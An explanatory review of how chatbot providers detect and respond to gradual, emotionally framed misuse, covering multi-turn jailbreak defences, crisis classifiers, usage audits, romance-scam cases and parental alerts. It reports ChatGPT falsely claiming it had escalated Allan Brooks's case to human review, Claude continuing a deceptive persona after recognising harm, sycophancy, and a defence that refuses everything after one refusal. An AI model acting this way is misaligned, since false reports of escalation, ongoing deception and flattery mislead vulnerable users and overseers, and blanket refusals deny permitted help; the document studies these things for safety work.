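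*THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to rate the risk of the latest message, R, from 1 to 5, and to assess whether the history shows harmful intent and whether the previous reply may have furthered it. If H is the combined concern about the history and the previous reply, the risk score is R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × H. H counts fully when the latest message looks harmless (R = 1) and not at all when the message already has the highest risk rating (R = 5). This formula is sensible for gradual misuse, in which the latest message often looks harmless. The score increases further if it has not fallen over three consecutive turns.

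This defence cut the success rate of two kinds of automated multi-turn attack against two small models from 73%–100% to 0.2%–4.0%. Over-refusal rates on harmless single prompts rose from 9.6% to 12.4% for one model and from 16.0% to 18.8% for the other. The checks also added about 15 to 22 seconds of computing per turn on one consumer graphics card, mostly to reread the conversation history.

A less visible drawback of THRD is that it refuses everything after its first refusal. Removing this rule raised one attack's success rate from 1.6% to 5.2%, so the rule helps against persistent attackers. But the over-refusal test used single prompts and couldn't measure the rule's effect on long conversations. One false alarm would end the conversation for someone in distress. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may be too conservative for general-purpose chatbots.

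*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) offers a defence with a mathematical guarantee about how many attacks it stops. It updates a score after each exchange and halts the conversation if the score falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer collects example attacks, marks the first unsafe reply in each, and finds the least strict threshold that stops enough of them in time. With 60 examples and a target of 90%, the threshold must stop at least 55 of them. A new attack from the same source then has at least a 90% chance of being stopped before the user sees an unsafe reply.

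The guarantee holds for any scoring method and even for small sets of examples, but it assumes that new attacks come from the same source as the examples. It can fail if real attackers behave differently from the people or programs that produced those examples. When the researchers calibrated Conf-Guard on some attack strategies and tested it on others, the promised rate held in most cases but not all. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, since a system that immediately halted every conversation would satisfy it.

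False alarms therefore need a separate test. When Conf-Guard's threshold was set to halt 5% of harmless conversations, 3.4% to 12.5% of attacks written by a language model got through. In a test with human-written attacks and real harmless chats, 19.8% of attacks got through, or 47.2% if the chatbot was instructed to put compliance ahead of safety. A version that decided after reading only the user's messages let 61.6% of the human-written attacks continue past their first malicious message. This measure is stricter, because the chatbot might still have refused, but the result suggests that the chatbot's replies contain much of the information useful for detecting attacks.

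Part of Conf-Guard's score measures how much the latest message or reply differs from a stored set of harmless ones. This could work poorly for emotional misuse. An unusual account of grief may look suspicious because few people write that way, while a short friendly note to a stranger looks like thousands of others, even if it is meant to do harm. The harmless set would at least need to include examples from conversations with people in distress.

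False positive rates vary widely between conversation-level defences, and can also depend on the text used to set a detector's threshold. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) describes a system that needs very little computation, because it only looks for suspicious phrases and adds up the matches. It caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged only 1.2% of 10,066 harmless conversations, mostly ones involving role-play, creative writing or discussion of what AI can do. Because it relies on telltale phrases, it would presumably miss a user whose wording is ordinary throughout. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), one detector flagged 11.6% of about 1,000 ordinary chats when the researchers set its threshold on one version of their test, and 20.0% when they set it on a reworded version. Another detector flagged none in either case.

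### Detecting a crisis as it develops

Most of these defences target people trying to defeat a safeguard. The system in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* instead looks for a risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others that emerges during an emotional conversation. A lightweight classifier checks the latest message together with all the previous turns. If it detects a possible risk, a second model reasons about the conversation and tries to rule out metaphors, exaggeration and accounts of past events.

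Licensed psychologists labelled the simulated conversations used to test the system. It detected 92% of the conversations in which they saw risk and wrongly flagged 15% of the others. Those are good results for such ambiguous material, but detecting risk somewhere in a conversation is easier than detecting it in time. The system found only 57% of the individual risky turns. In 55% of the unsafe conversations, it first flagged risk at the same turn as the psychologists. It was one turn late in 14% and at least two turns late in 21%.

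Some of the delay reflects uncertainty about when risk begins. When more than one psychologist considered a conversation unsafe, they placed the start of the risk at the same turn 61% of the time and more than one turn apart 25% of the time. A classifier can't match a single correct turn if experts don't agree on one. A two-turn delay could still matter a great deal if the user asks for something dangerous during it.

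Harm to others was harder to judge than self-harm. In the main results, the researchers counted a conversation as risky if at least one psychologist did, and by that standard 84% of the system's harm-to-others labels were correct. When they used the majority view instead, the figure fell to 55%, while the self-harm results barely changed. Anger at a former partner may or may not be a warning sign, and reading more of the conversation doesn't always make that clear.

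### Joining up separate conversations

Information that changes the meaning of a request may also be in an earlier conversation. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, measured how much this matters in real use. They collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found 15,555 conversations about health. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the safety of ChatGPT's replies, first with only the recent turns of the same conversation and then with a profile drawn from the user's earlier conversations.

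In the first pass, it rated 21% to 26% of conversations as high-risk, depending on the country. Adding the profile raised that share by 13 to 17 percentage points. About one in four conversations that had seemed safe were now rated unsafe for the particular person asking. Ratings changed most for conversations about fitness, followed by those about emotional well-being.

This is evidence that earlier conversations contain safety information, but it does not show that a classifier could use that information to detect misuse. The study dealt with unsafe advice, not harmful aims, and no clinician checked the ratings. A language model that has just read a list of someone's vulnerabilities may also become more cautious about everything. The profiles create a privacy risk too, because they could include the user's mental state, family situation and finances, and the facts that made the ratings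 more informative were often the ones people would least want a company to compile.

With its safety summaries, announced in May 2026, OpenAI tries to keep only a small part of that information. For example, a user might tell ChatGPT on Monday that he wants to make a colleague suffer for humiliating him, then ask in a new chat on Thursday for help finding out where she parks. A note about Monday's conversation could lead the model to treat Thursday's question differently.

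A model trained for safety reasoning writes these notes. They are short, factual and limited to context that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited but unspecified time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. They are not meant to personalise ChatGPT or act as long-term memory. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note, how much earlier context to include and how long the model should consider it.

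OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use this context to calm the situation, withhold dangerous details or suggest a safer alternative. The summaries therefore provide information, but the model still has to interpret the new request. The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, but it doesn't mention fraud or emotional manipulation.

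OpenAI reported that, in deliberately difficult tests, safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

The announcement gives no baselines and doesn't specify whether these gains are relative or in percentage points. A rise from 20% to 30% and a rise from 40% to 90% could both count as a 50% improvement. Since no score can exceed 100%, the earlier rate of safe responses in the long conversations about suicide and self-harm was at most 67% if the gain was relative, or 50% if it was in percentage points. Either way, the earlier version failed at least a third of these cases, and the new version might still fail many of them.

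It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the summaries. Gains within a single conversation probably come from the updated policies and training that OpenAI introduced at the same time, since the model normally already has the earlier messages. Gains across conversations are better evidence for the summaries, but the model had also learned to use context more carefully, and OpenAI doesn't report the two effects separately.

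In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying because a mistaken note could make ChatGPT wary of a user in later chats for something they never said. In ordinary conversations, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes. That result is reassuring about everyday use, but it doesn't measure how often the system writes a note about somebody who poses no risk.

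### What no classifier can read

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes a detector that lists the potentially harmful materials a user has obtained in separate sessions and raises an alarm when enough of them fit together. Harmless sessions add nothing to the list, so they can't dilute it as they diluted GradSafe's signal. But the list is tied to one user ID, so it would miss materials obtained through other accounts. The researchers assume that the person doesn't spread the work over several accounts, and they leave other ways of connecting activity, such as internet addresses, to future work.

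Magnet also depends on experts to specify in advance which materials make up a harmful project. That is feasible for a phishing kit (a ready-made set of tools for stealing passwords) but much harder for a deception that uses sympathy, small talk and publicly available opening hours.

Switching to another company's chatbot also interrupts a user's record, because providers don't normally share their notes. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer may have no provider watching. Companies could share warnings about users, but more companies would then hold records of people's worst moments, and a mistaken warning would be harder to correct.

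Other evidence never reaches any chatbot. If the man with the climbing questions never mentions that his former girlfriend has blocked him, a classifier with access to every message he has ever sent might still identify him only as someone who wants to meet people at a climbing gym.

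## What do records of real use show?

Emotional conversations make up a small share of chatbot use, and seriously worrying ones are rarer still, but popular chatbots have so many users that even rare problems affect many people. Much less is known about how often gradual, emotionally framed misuse occurs. OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis, and Anthropic has estimated how often people hand their judgement over to Claude, but neither estimate covers people who use emotion to get harmful help. The public evidence on misuse against other people comes mainly from cases that the companies caught and chose to publish.

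### How many users show signs of a crisis

The best-known estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs) |
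| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at about that time, so 0.15% is around 1.2 million people and 0.07% is around 560,000. The groups overlap, so adding these numbers would count some people twice. More people are affected over a year than in a single week, unless the same people show the signs every week.

OpenAI produced the estimates by writing detailed guides to the signs of each problem, having outside clinicians check the definitions, and measuring how often its systems found those signs in real traffic. Signs this rare are difficult to measure. Suppose 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning, and a detector catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1.15% of users, nearly eight times the true share, and 87% of the people it flagged would be false positives.

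OpenAI says it must accept some false positives to find enough real cases, and that small changes in method can shift the results considerably. The announcement doesn't give the detector's error rates or explain whether the estimates correct for them. OpenAI also called the analysis initial and said its results might change materially. The figures are best treated as rough orders of magnitude, and they are more than a year old.

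They also measure users' need for help, not misuse or failures of the safeguards. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a suicide plan has done nothing wrong and may get a good reply.

### An audit of 20,000 conversations

*Beyond Simulations*, a study from January 2026, examined such conversations with Ash, the mental health chatbot with a separate classifier for suicide risk. Psychologists read some of the conversations. Four of the six researchers work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI.

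The researchers first ran published test sets on Ash's language model without its classifier or other product safeguards. On questions about self-harm, eating disorders and drug use, 6.2% of Ash's replies were potentially harmful, compared with 18% to 52% for six general-purpose models. Adding an innocent-sounding purpose to the self-harm questions raised Ash's rate from 0.4% to 10%. Another test consisted of several attempts within one conversation to get self-harm information by changing the stated reason for asking. Nearly all the models resisted almost every time, so the test could no longer distinguish good models from better ones.

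The researchers then randomly sampled 10,000 real conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share data for research. A language model checked each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Psychologists read the conversations that the model flagged but Ash's own classifier had missed, and recorded whether the risk was real and whether Ash had offered crisis resources, such as a helpline.

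| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that had to find risk for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The psychologists found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 264 of the 344 conversations they read, or 77%. The drop in flags from 576 to 224 is mostly due to the stricter rule, which the team adopted because the psychologists couldn't keep up with the false positives. September would have had 258 flags under the December rule.

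The failure rate depends heavily on which conversations are counted. Three failures are 0.015% of the 20,000 conversations, 0.38% of the 800 flagged ones and 3.75% of the 80 that psychologists confirmed. The paper emphasises the 0.38%, but psychologists didn't read most of those 800 conversations, so we don't know how many involved real risk. The 3.75% is more useful for judging the layers of protection, because it measures how often Ash's conversational model also failed to offer crisis resources when the classifier had missed a confirmed risk.

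In one conversation, a user explained a private code in which symbols and colours stood for self-harm and levels of danger, and later used only the code. The classifier missed the coded messages, but the model interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources.

Psychologists also read 600 randomly chosen conversations, without seeing the automated results, to look for cases the automated check had missed. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. From this, the researchers calculate that failures probably occur in no more than 0.5% of all conversations. The sample is much less informative about conversations with people at risk, because it included only six. If Ash failed to offer crisis resources in 39% of such conversations, it would still have about a 5% chance of offering them in all six.

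The 6.2% and the 0.015% measure different things, so the roughly 400-fold gap between them doesn't show how much tests exaggerate the danger. The test counted replies with harmful content, while the audit counted at-risk conversations with no crisis resources. A reply that gave a helpline number followed by dangerous details would fail the test and pass the audit. The audit can also be too strict. In one of its three failures, Ash calmed a user who wanted to self-harm, and the user later reported that the urge had passed. The user had received crisis resources a week earlier and did again three days later.

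### How people use Claude for support and advice

Anthropic studies ordinary Claude conversations with Clio, a tool designed to reveal patterns without exposing individual users. Language models label each conversation and summarise the relevant behaviour. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. This lets researchers study millions of conversations, but they can't follow a person from one conversation to the next.

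Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found that 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations were emotional or personal exchanges, including advice, coaching, counselling, companionship and romantic roleplay. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. In some longer exchanges, users who came for coaching or counselling ended up treating Claude as a companion.

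Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons. Most people asking for support haven't said anything that needs pushback, so the figure doesn't measure how often Claude missed a danger. Users' language also tended to become slightly more positive by the end, though Anthropic notes that this may partly be because people normally describe a problem first and discuss it more neutrally later. The study didn't examine delusions or extreme use, and it covered a general-purpose assistant for adults. Rates could be much higher on an app built for companionship.

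Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that people asked what they should do in their own lives in about 6% of conversations sampled in March and April 2026. This is a different category that includes careers, health and money, so the higher figure doesn't show that emotional use doubled in a year.

An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations but 25% of those about relationships. One common form was agreeing that another person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. Another was reading romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because the user wanted Claude to. This second form could be dangerous with a user like the man with the climbing questions, who may take a polite reply as encouragement to keep pursuing his former girlfriend.

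Sycophancy appeared in 18% of guidance conversations in which the user pushed back and 9% of the others. This fits the idea that pushback makes models more sycophantic, but doesn't prove it, since people may push back most on the questions that are hardest to answer neutrally. Anthropic used the patterns it found to create training examples for Claude Opus 4.7. In a test where models continued real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic on relationship questions half as often as Opus 4.6. Other parts of the training had also changed, so the examples may not account for all of the improvement.

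### Letting the model decide

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which people risk losing control of their own beliefs and choices. They used Clio to study 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They call this risk "disempowerment potential" and divide it into three kinds:

- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs.
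- **Value judgement distortion:** the user leaves moral judgements to Claude.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over personal decisions or actions, such as what to write to a partner.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. At those rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 with signs of severe vulnerability.

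Rates also varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of Claude's use. The average is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in conversations where emotional misuse is most likely.

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because transcripts rarely show what someone did afterwards. They found signs that a user had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. In another 0.018%, they found signs that a user had acted in a way that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and regretting it. These figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

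The study also found that in most of the groups involving distorted beliefs, the distortion intensified over the conversation as the user sought validation, received it and built on it. Users who handed over moral judgements or actions to Claude more often kept asking for the same sort of help, without escalation. A system that looks only for escalation could therefore miss someone who depends on Claude equally throughout a conversation.

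User ratings wouldn't reliably reveal the problem either. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only when conversations showed signs of distorted actions or value judgements, which often included expressions of regret. In the same feedback data, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the choice of which conversations to rate had changed.

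The labels are approximate. Claude Opus 4.5's labels were within one severity level of human raters' labels more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so an error of one level can decide whether a conversation counts as moderate or worse. The initial screening also missed slightly more than 10% of the relevant conversations in validation.

A bigger limitation for evidence on misuse is that the screening was designed to remove users who showed malicious intent, on the reasonable grounds that Claude shouldn't empower them. Some of what remained still looks troubling. In one group, users had Claude script romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, with instructions on when to send them and "psychological manipulation tactics". Sharma and colleagues treat the users as the people at risk because they had stopped writing in their own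 voice, but the recipients were also at risk and didn't know that Claude had written the messages.

### Romance and investment fraud

Threat reports describe accounts that a company has investigated and banned, so they cover the malicious users whom Sharma and colleagues tried to exclude. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described accounts that translated and generated comments for a Cambodian network running romance-baiting scams on social media. According to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), most of the scammers' interactions with ChatGPT involved fairly simple tasks such as translation. Some users also pasted in what appeared to be messages from their targets and asked ChatGPT to reply as an invented investment expert.

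OpenAI divides these scams into three stages: making contact, creating strong emotion and taking the money. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) follows one operation, which OpenAI named "Date Bait", through all three. The scammers advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men. A chatbot built on OpenAI's models played a flirtatious receptionist, then sent the men to Telegram, where human operators used ChatGPT to continue the conversation. Once the scammers had gained a man's trust, a "mentor" pressed him to pay for a series of tasks, using messages that ChatGPT had written or translated.

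Many of these requests would look ordinary to a safeguard that checked each one separately. Immigrants, travellers and couples who don't share a language also ask for translations of affectionate messages, and many people want help replying warmly to someone they like. The requests are part of a fraud because the user has a false identity and plans to take money, but neither fact has to appear in the request.

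The scammers' office work was far more revealing than their love messages. The Date Bait group had ChatGPT write daily reports listing each victim and a "kill" value, the amount the scammers hoped to take in a final payment. In isolated cases, users asking for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". A monitoring system that reviewed a whole account could use this information to interpret the love messages. A lone scammer who kept no records in ChatGPT would be harder to identify.

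Outside tips have also helped companies find misuse. A lead from WhatsApp prompted the investigation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). It concerned a network in Cambodia that used dating personas to build trust before introducing fake investments in cryptocurrency and gold, and that may have interacted with hundreds of targets. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that an independent researcher had led it to a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users, which offered AI tools for romance scams. The bot's operators advertised Claude as the "high EQ" (emotionally intelligent) model. WhatsApp and the researcher could see where the messages went or how the service was sold, which a request to the model doesn't always reveal.

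Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the clearest example of deception that a single conversation didn't reveal. An app studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 Claude personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. That is an average of up to 94 messages per person, which is plenty to form an attachment. Users who used up their quota had to buy in-app coins to keep talking. The studio also hired real people for video calls, to convince users that the others were real too.

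The system prompt resembled one for an ordinary companion or roleplay app, and Anthropic found that no exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money. The prompt told the personas never to reveal that they were automated. This seems like a warning sign, but a legitimate roleplay app, whose users would know they were talking to a machine, might also tell a character to stay in role. Claude stayed in character in practically every exchange Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued anyway, including some in which the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress.

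Anthropic banned the accounts and informed other AI companies whose models the studio had used. Most of the accounts were linked to networks that resell access to Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic often catches such accounts through general checks for account abuse, which don't depend on recognising a romance scam from its messages. A scammer with a normal account in a supported country would avoid those particular checks.

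None of these reports can show how common emotional fraud is. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel rather than typical, and OpenAI relies largely on what the scammers typed, so it can't verify their claims about victims or income. The cases also over-represent groups that were large or careless enough to attract attention.

In 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to commit them. That is encouraging, but the true ratio would be lower if OpenAI failed to recognise some of the fraud. A scammer can also send the same translated message to hundreds of people, while someone checking a suspicious text protects only one.

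### Why test scores and live rates differ

A test made up entirely of risky conversations should produce a much higher failure rate than real use, even if the model behaves identically in both. If we count only failures in risky conversations, the failure rate in real use is the share of conversations that are risky multiplied by the failure rate within them. For example, if 1% of conversations involve self-harm and the model fails in 10% of those, it fails in 0.1% of all conversations. Both the 0.1% rate for real use and the 10% rate from a test containing only self-harm conversations would be correct.

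The model behaves differently in real use than in tests, because developers choose difficult test cases and simulated users often keep pressing after a refusal, while real people may change the subject or leave. OpenAI's October 2025 figures allow a comparison between tests and live traffic for the same update to GPT-5. The table shows the share of undesired replies in OpenAI's automated tests before and after the update, and how far that share fell in the tests and in real use.

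| Subject | Undesired replies in tests | Reduction in tests | Estimated reduction in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The tests showed a larger improvement than real use in two of the three subjects. One possible reason is that OpenAI picked some of the difficult test cases because the older model had failed on them, which would make almost any new model look better. The self-harm results from tests and real use agree more closely, although the real-world figure also includes the effect of other safeguards that OpenAI introduced. A test that is useful for finding weaknesses can therefore still give a poor estimate of how much an update helps users.

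Failure rates measured in real use can miss failures that a test is designed to expose. An automated detector may overlook the same indirect language that the chatbot failed to recognize, and so leave the failure uncounted.

To measure directly how often a chatbot fails people at risk, experts would have to read a random sample of its conversations, as the psychologists did with Ash, but a much larger one. To show with 95% confidence that a chatbot fails in no more than 1% of conversations involving self-harm, they would need about 300 such conversations with no failures. If 1% of all conversations involve self-harm, as in the Ash sample, they would have to read about 30,000 to find that many. Measuring gradual misuse may require an even larger sample, and the experts could still miss cases in which the user had revealed the harmful purpose in another chat.

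## What happens after a conversation is flagged?

A flag can protect people only if it leads to a response, and that response can fail even when the flag was accurate. In June 2025, OpenAI's misuse scanners flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in British Columbia, and the company banned her without telling the police. Eight months later, according to Canadian police, she killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported the ban within days of the attack.

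Better detection may not help much if the later steps often fail. As an invented example, suppose a classifier catches 90% of dangerous conversations, reviewers read half of those in time, they act on half of what they read, and the action works half the time. The system then prevents harm in about 11% of dangerous cases. A perfect classifier would raise that to 12.5%, while getting every flagged conversation to a reviewer in time would double it to 22.5%.

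### From a crisis banner to a police report

The mildest response is a crisis banner. On claude.ai, a classifier scans the active conversation for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. When it finds them, a banner offers a helpline number, local services or a chat with a trained professional. Anthropic gets these listings from ThroughLine, which maintains a network of helplines in more than 170 countries. Nobody contacts the user, who can ignore the banner and keep typing. False positives therefore do little harm, and it is reasonable to show the banner to fiction writers too.

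A provider can also change how the chatbot answers. OpenAI has moved sensitive conversations to models it considers safer, although the new model presumably continues from the old one's replies and has to contradict any bad ones. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the company announced in October 2026 that when someone's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will become more conservative about sharing information that could be misused. Like the safety summaries, this depends on carrying information from one chat to the next.

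According to the same announcement, ChatGPT will be able to close a chat when the user keeps fixating on seriously hurting another person. This stops the model from contributing further to that chat, but doesn't stop the user from opening another.

Next, human reviewers at OpenAI decide whether a flagged user has broken the rules, may be about to commit violence, needs a deeper investigation or poses little risk. They can't do this for everyone. OpenAI's 2025 estimate implied that about 1.2 million people a week might show signs of suicidal planning, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material.

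If reviewers find a violation, the provider can warn the user, limit the account or close it. If the violation involves planning violence, OpenAI aims to close the account immediately, ban the user's other accounts and detect attempts to open new ones. The user can appeal.

Other responses involve someone outside the company. Parents can link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's, and OpenAI may notify them by email, text message or push notification if its software and reviewers detect possible acute distress. The parents receive only the information they need to support the teenager's safety and cannot read the conversations. In July 2026, OpenAI said it would also tell linked parents when a teenager breaks its rules on violence, as Moon reported in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (2026). In April 2026, OpenAI announced plans to let adults choose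 a "trusted contact" in advance. Anthropic requires users of claude.ai to be at least 18 and disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors.

The most serious response is a report to the police. OpenAI's test is whether a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user has not spelled out the target, means and timing. In August 2025 the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

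Police can also ask OpenAI for user data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026, along with 146 other requests for content. These are separate from OpenAI's own referrals.

### Allan Brooks and the escalation that never happened

Over nearly a month in May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded a user named Allan Brooks that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. The model helped create this harm, but the case is relevant here because Brooks himself eventually tried to raise the alarm.

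With Brooks's permission, Steven Adler analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words. Adler isn't a neutral observer. Fortune (2025) describes him as a former OpenAI safety researcher who publicly warned when he left that AI labs were racing ahead without robust safety. But his main finding is easy to check against the transcripts, and OpenAI confirmed the technical part of it.

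*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) explains that ChatGPT had no way to trigger a human review of Brooks's conversation and couldn't see whether any automatic flag existed. OpenAI confirmed both points to Adler by email. Yet when Brooks wrote that OpenAI needed to know what had happened, ChatGPT claimed to be escalating the conversation for internal review. Brooks asked whether this was true, and ChatGPT replied that his distress had triggered an automatic flag and that it had also raised one manually. Hours later it told him that the conversation was awaiting human review as a high-severity incident.

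A false promise of this kind can be worse than no response, since someone who believes help is coming may stop looking for it. Adler mentions another distressed user, who believed he was reaching OpenAI's executives through ChatGPT and died in April 2025. Adler proposes that developers give the model an accurate list of its own features and test whether it describes them honestly.

Brooks then wrote directly to OpenAI's support staff to report severe psychological harm. The first personal reply explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. He objected, and the next reply was a general message about chatbots making mistakes. He sent files of excerpts but still got no sign that anyone had read them. Brooks had described the problem to the company in plain language, so OpenAI didn't need a classifier to detect it.

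Classifiers flagged the conversation only afterwards, when Adler ran them on the transcript himself. He used some of a set that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released in March 2025 for research on emotional well-being. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, in a sample of 200 messages they labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique. OpenAI had called the research a first step and had not committed to using the tools in its product. Futurism noted that the company hadn't said it was using them.

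Adler's test is good evidence that existing software could detect a strong signal in the conversation. It is weaker evidence that a live alarm would have worked, because he reports results for only one conversation, chosen because it was extreme. A classifier for agreement might also flag a large share of ordinary chats, so the threshold for action would have to account for them.

### What the Raine family alleges

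The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that the company's systems flagged his messages about self-harm during the conversations, and that no effective response followed.

OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Both accounts are claims by parties to a lawsuit, not findings by a court.

If the family is right about the flags, better detection alone would not have protected him. A helpline number is a sensible response to a first disclosure, but it has evidently not been enough when someone keeps returning to the subject. A system that assesses each message separately cannot detect this pattern. A week-to-week rise in flags would be a better trigger for human review than any single message.

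In August 2025, OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. It gave the example of a chatbot that points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages gives an answer that goes against its safeguards. Gizmodo reported this admission, as well as OpenAI's practice of sending threats against other people for human review. OpenAI's statement is about the product in general and doesn't establish what happened in Adam Raine's conversations.

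By September 2026, OpenAI faced over 50 lawsuits claiming consumer harm or wrongful death, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026). Thirty of them were new suits over Tumbler Ridge.

### Parents who heard nothing

Parental alerts are easier for outsiders to test than most other responses to a flagged conversation, since a tester can play both the teenager and the parent. In October 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, an advocacy group formerly called the Center for Countering Digital Hate, set up four pairs of linked ChatGPT accounts in the US, Canada, the UK and Ireland. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (2026) describes the method. Each teen account gave the user's age as 13 and used the free version. The researchers waited at least a day after linking the accounts, then asked the same 30 questions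 about eating disorders, substance abuse, suicide and self-harm from each teen account, in a new conversation every time.

The British and Irish parents each got a warning within 15 minutes of the questions turning to suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents got no warning, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the test ended. No parent got a warning about eating disorders, even though the researchers judged half of ChatGPT's first answers on that subject harmful.

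Four accounts are too few to show that the alerts work in Europe but not in North America. If two of the four triggered alerts at random, both would be in the same region one time in three.

The researchers also pressed ChatGPT for up to 20 more minutes in each of the 71 tests, out of 120, where they had judged its first answer safe. They often presented the question as homework or fiction, and another 49 tests produced a harmful answer. This persistence was closer to gradual misuse than the single questions were, but it triggered only one more alert, which told the Irish parent that OpenAI would pause the teenager's account. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that the group doesn't apply its method consistently across AI products.

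A larger test by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, points to the same weakness. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reports no alerts on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts, despite explicit talk of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. One tester, posing as a 13-year-old, talked for 15 minutes about harming herself, and another session lasted 30 minutes. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that even an hour of such conversation brought no warning.

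Alerts did arrive on some older accounts with weeks of sensitive history. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) counts two alerts in total, and reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. Waiting for a history to build up would be a reasonable way to reduce false alarms, but it would miss a teenager who opens an account during a crisis. It also can't fully explain when alerts are sent, because the British and Irish accounts were new when their alerts arrived.

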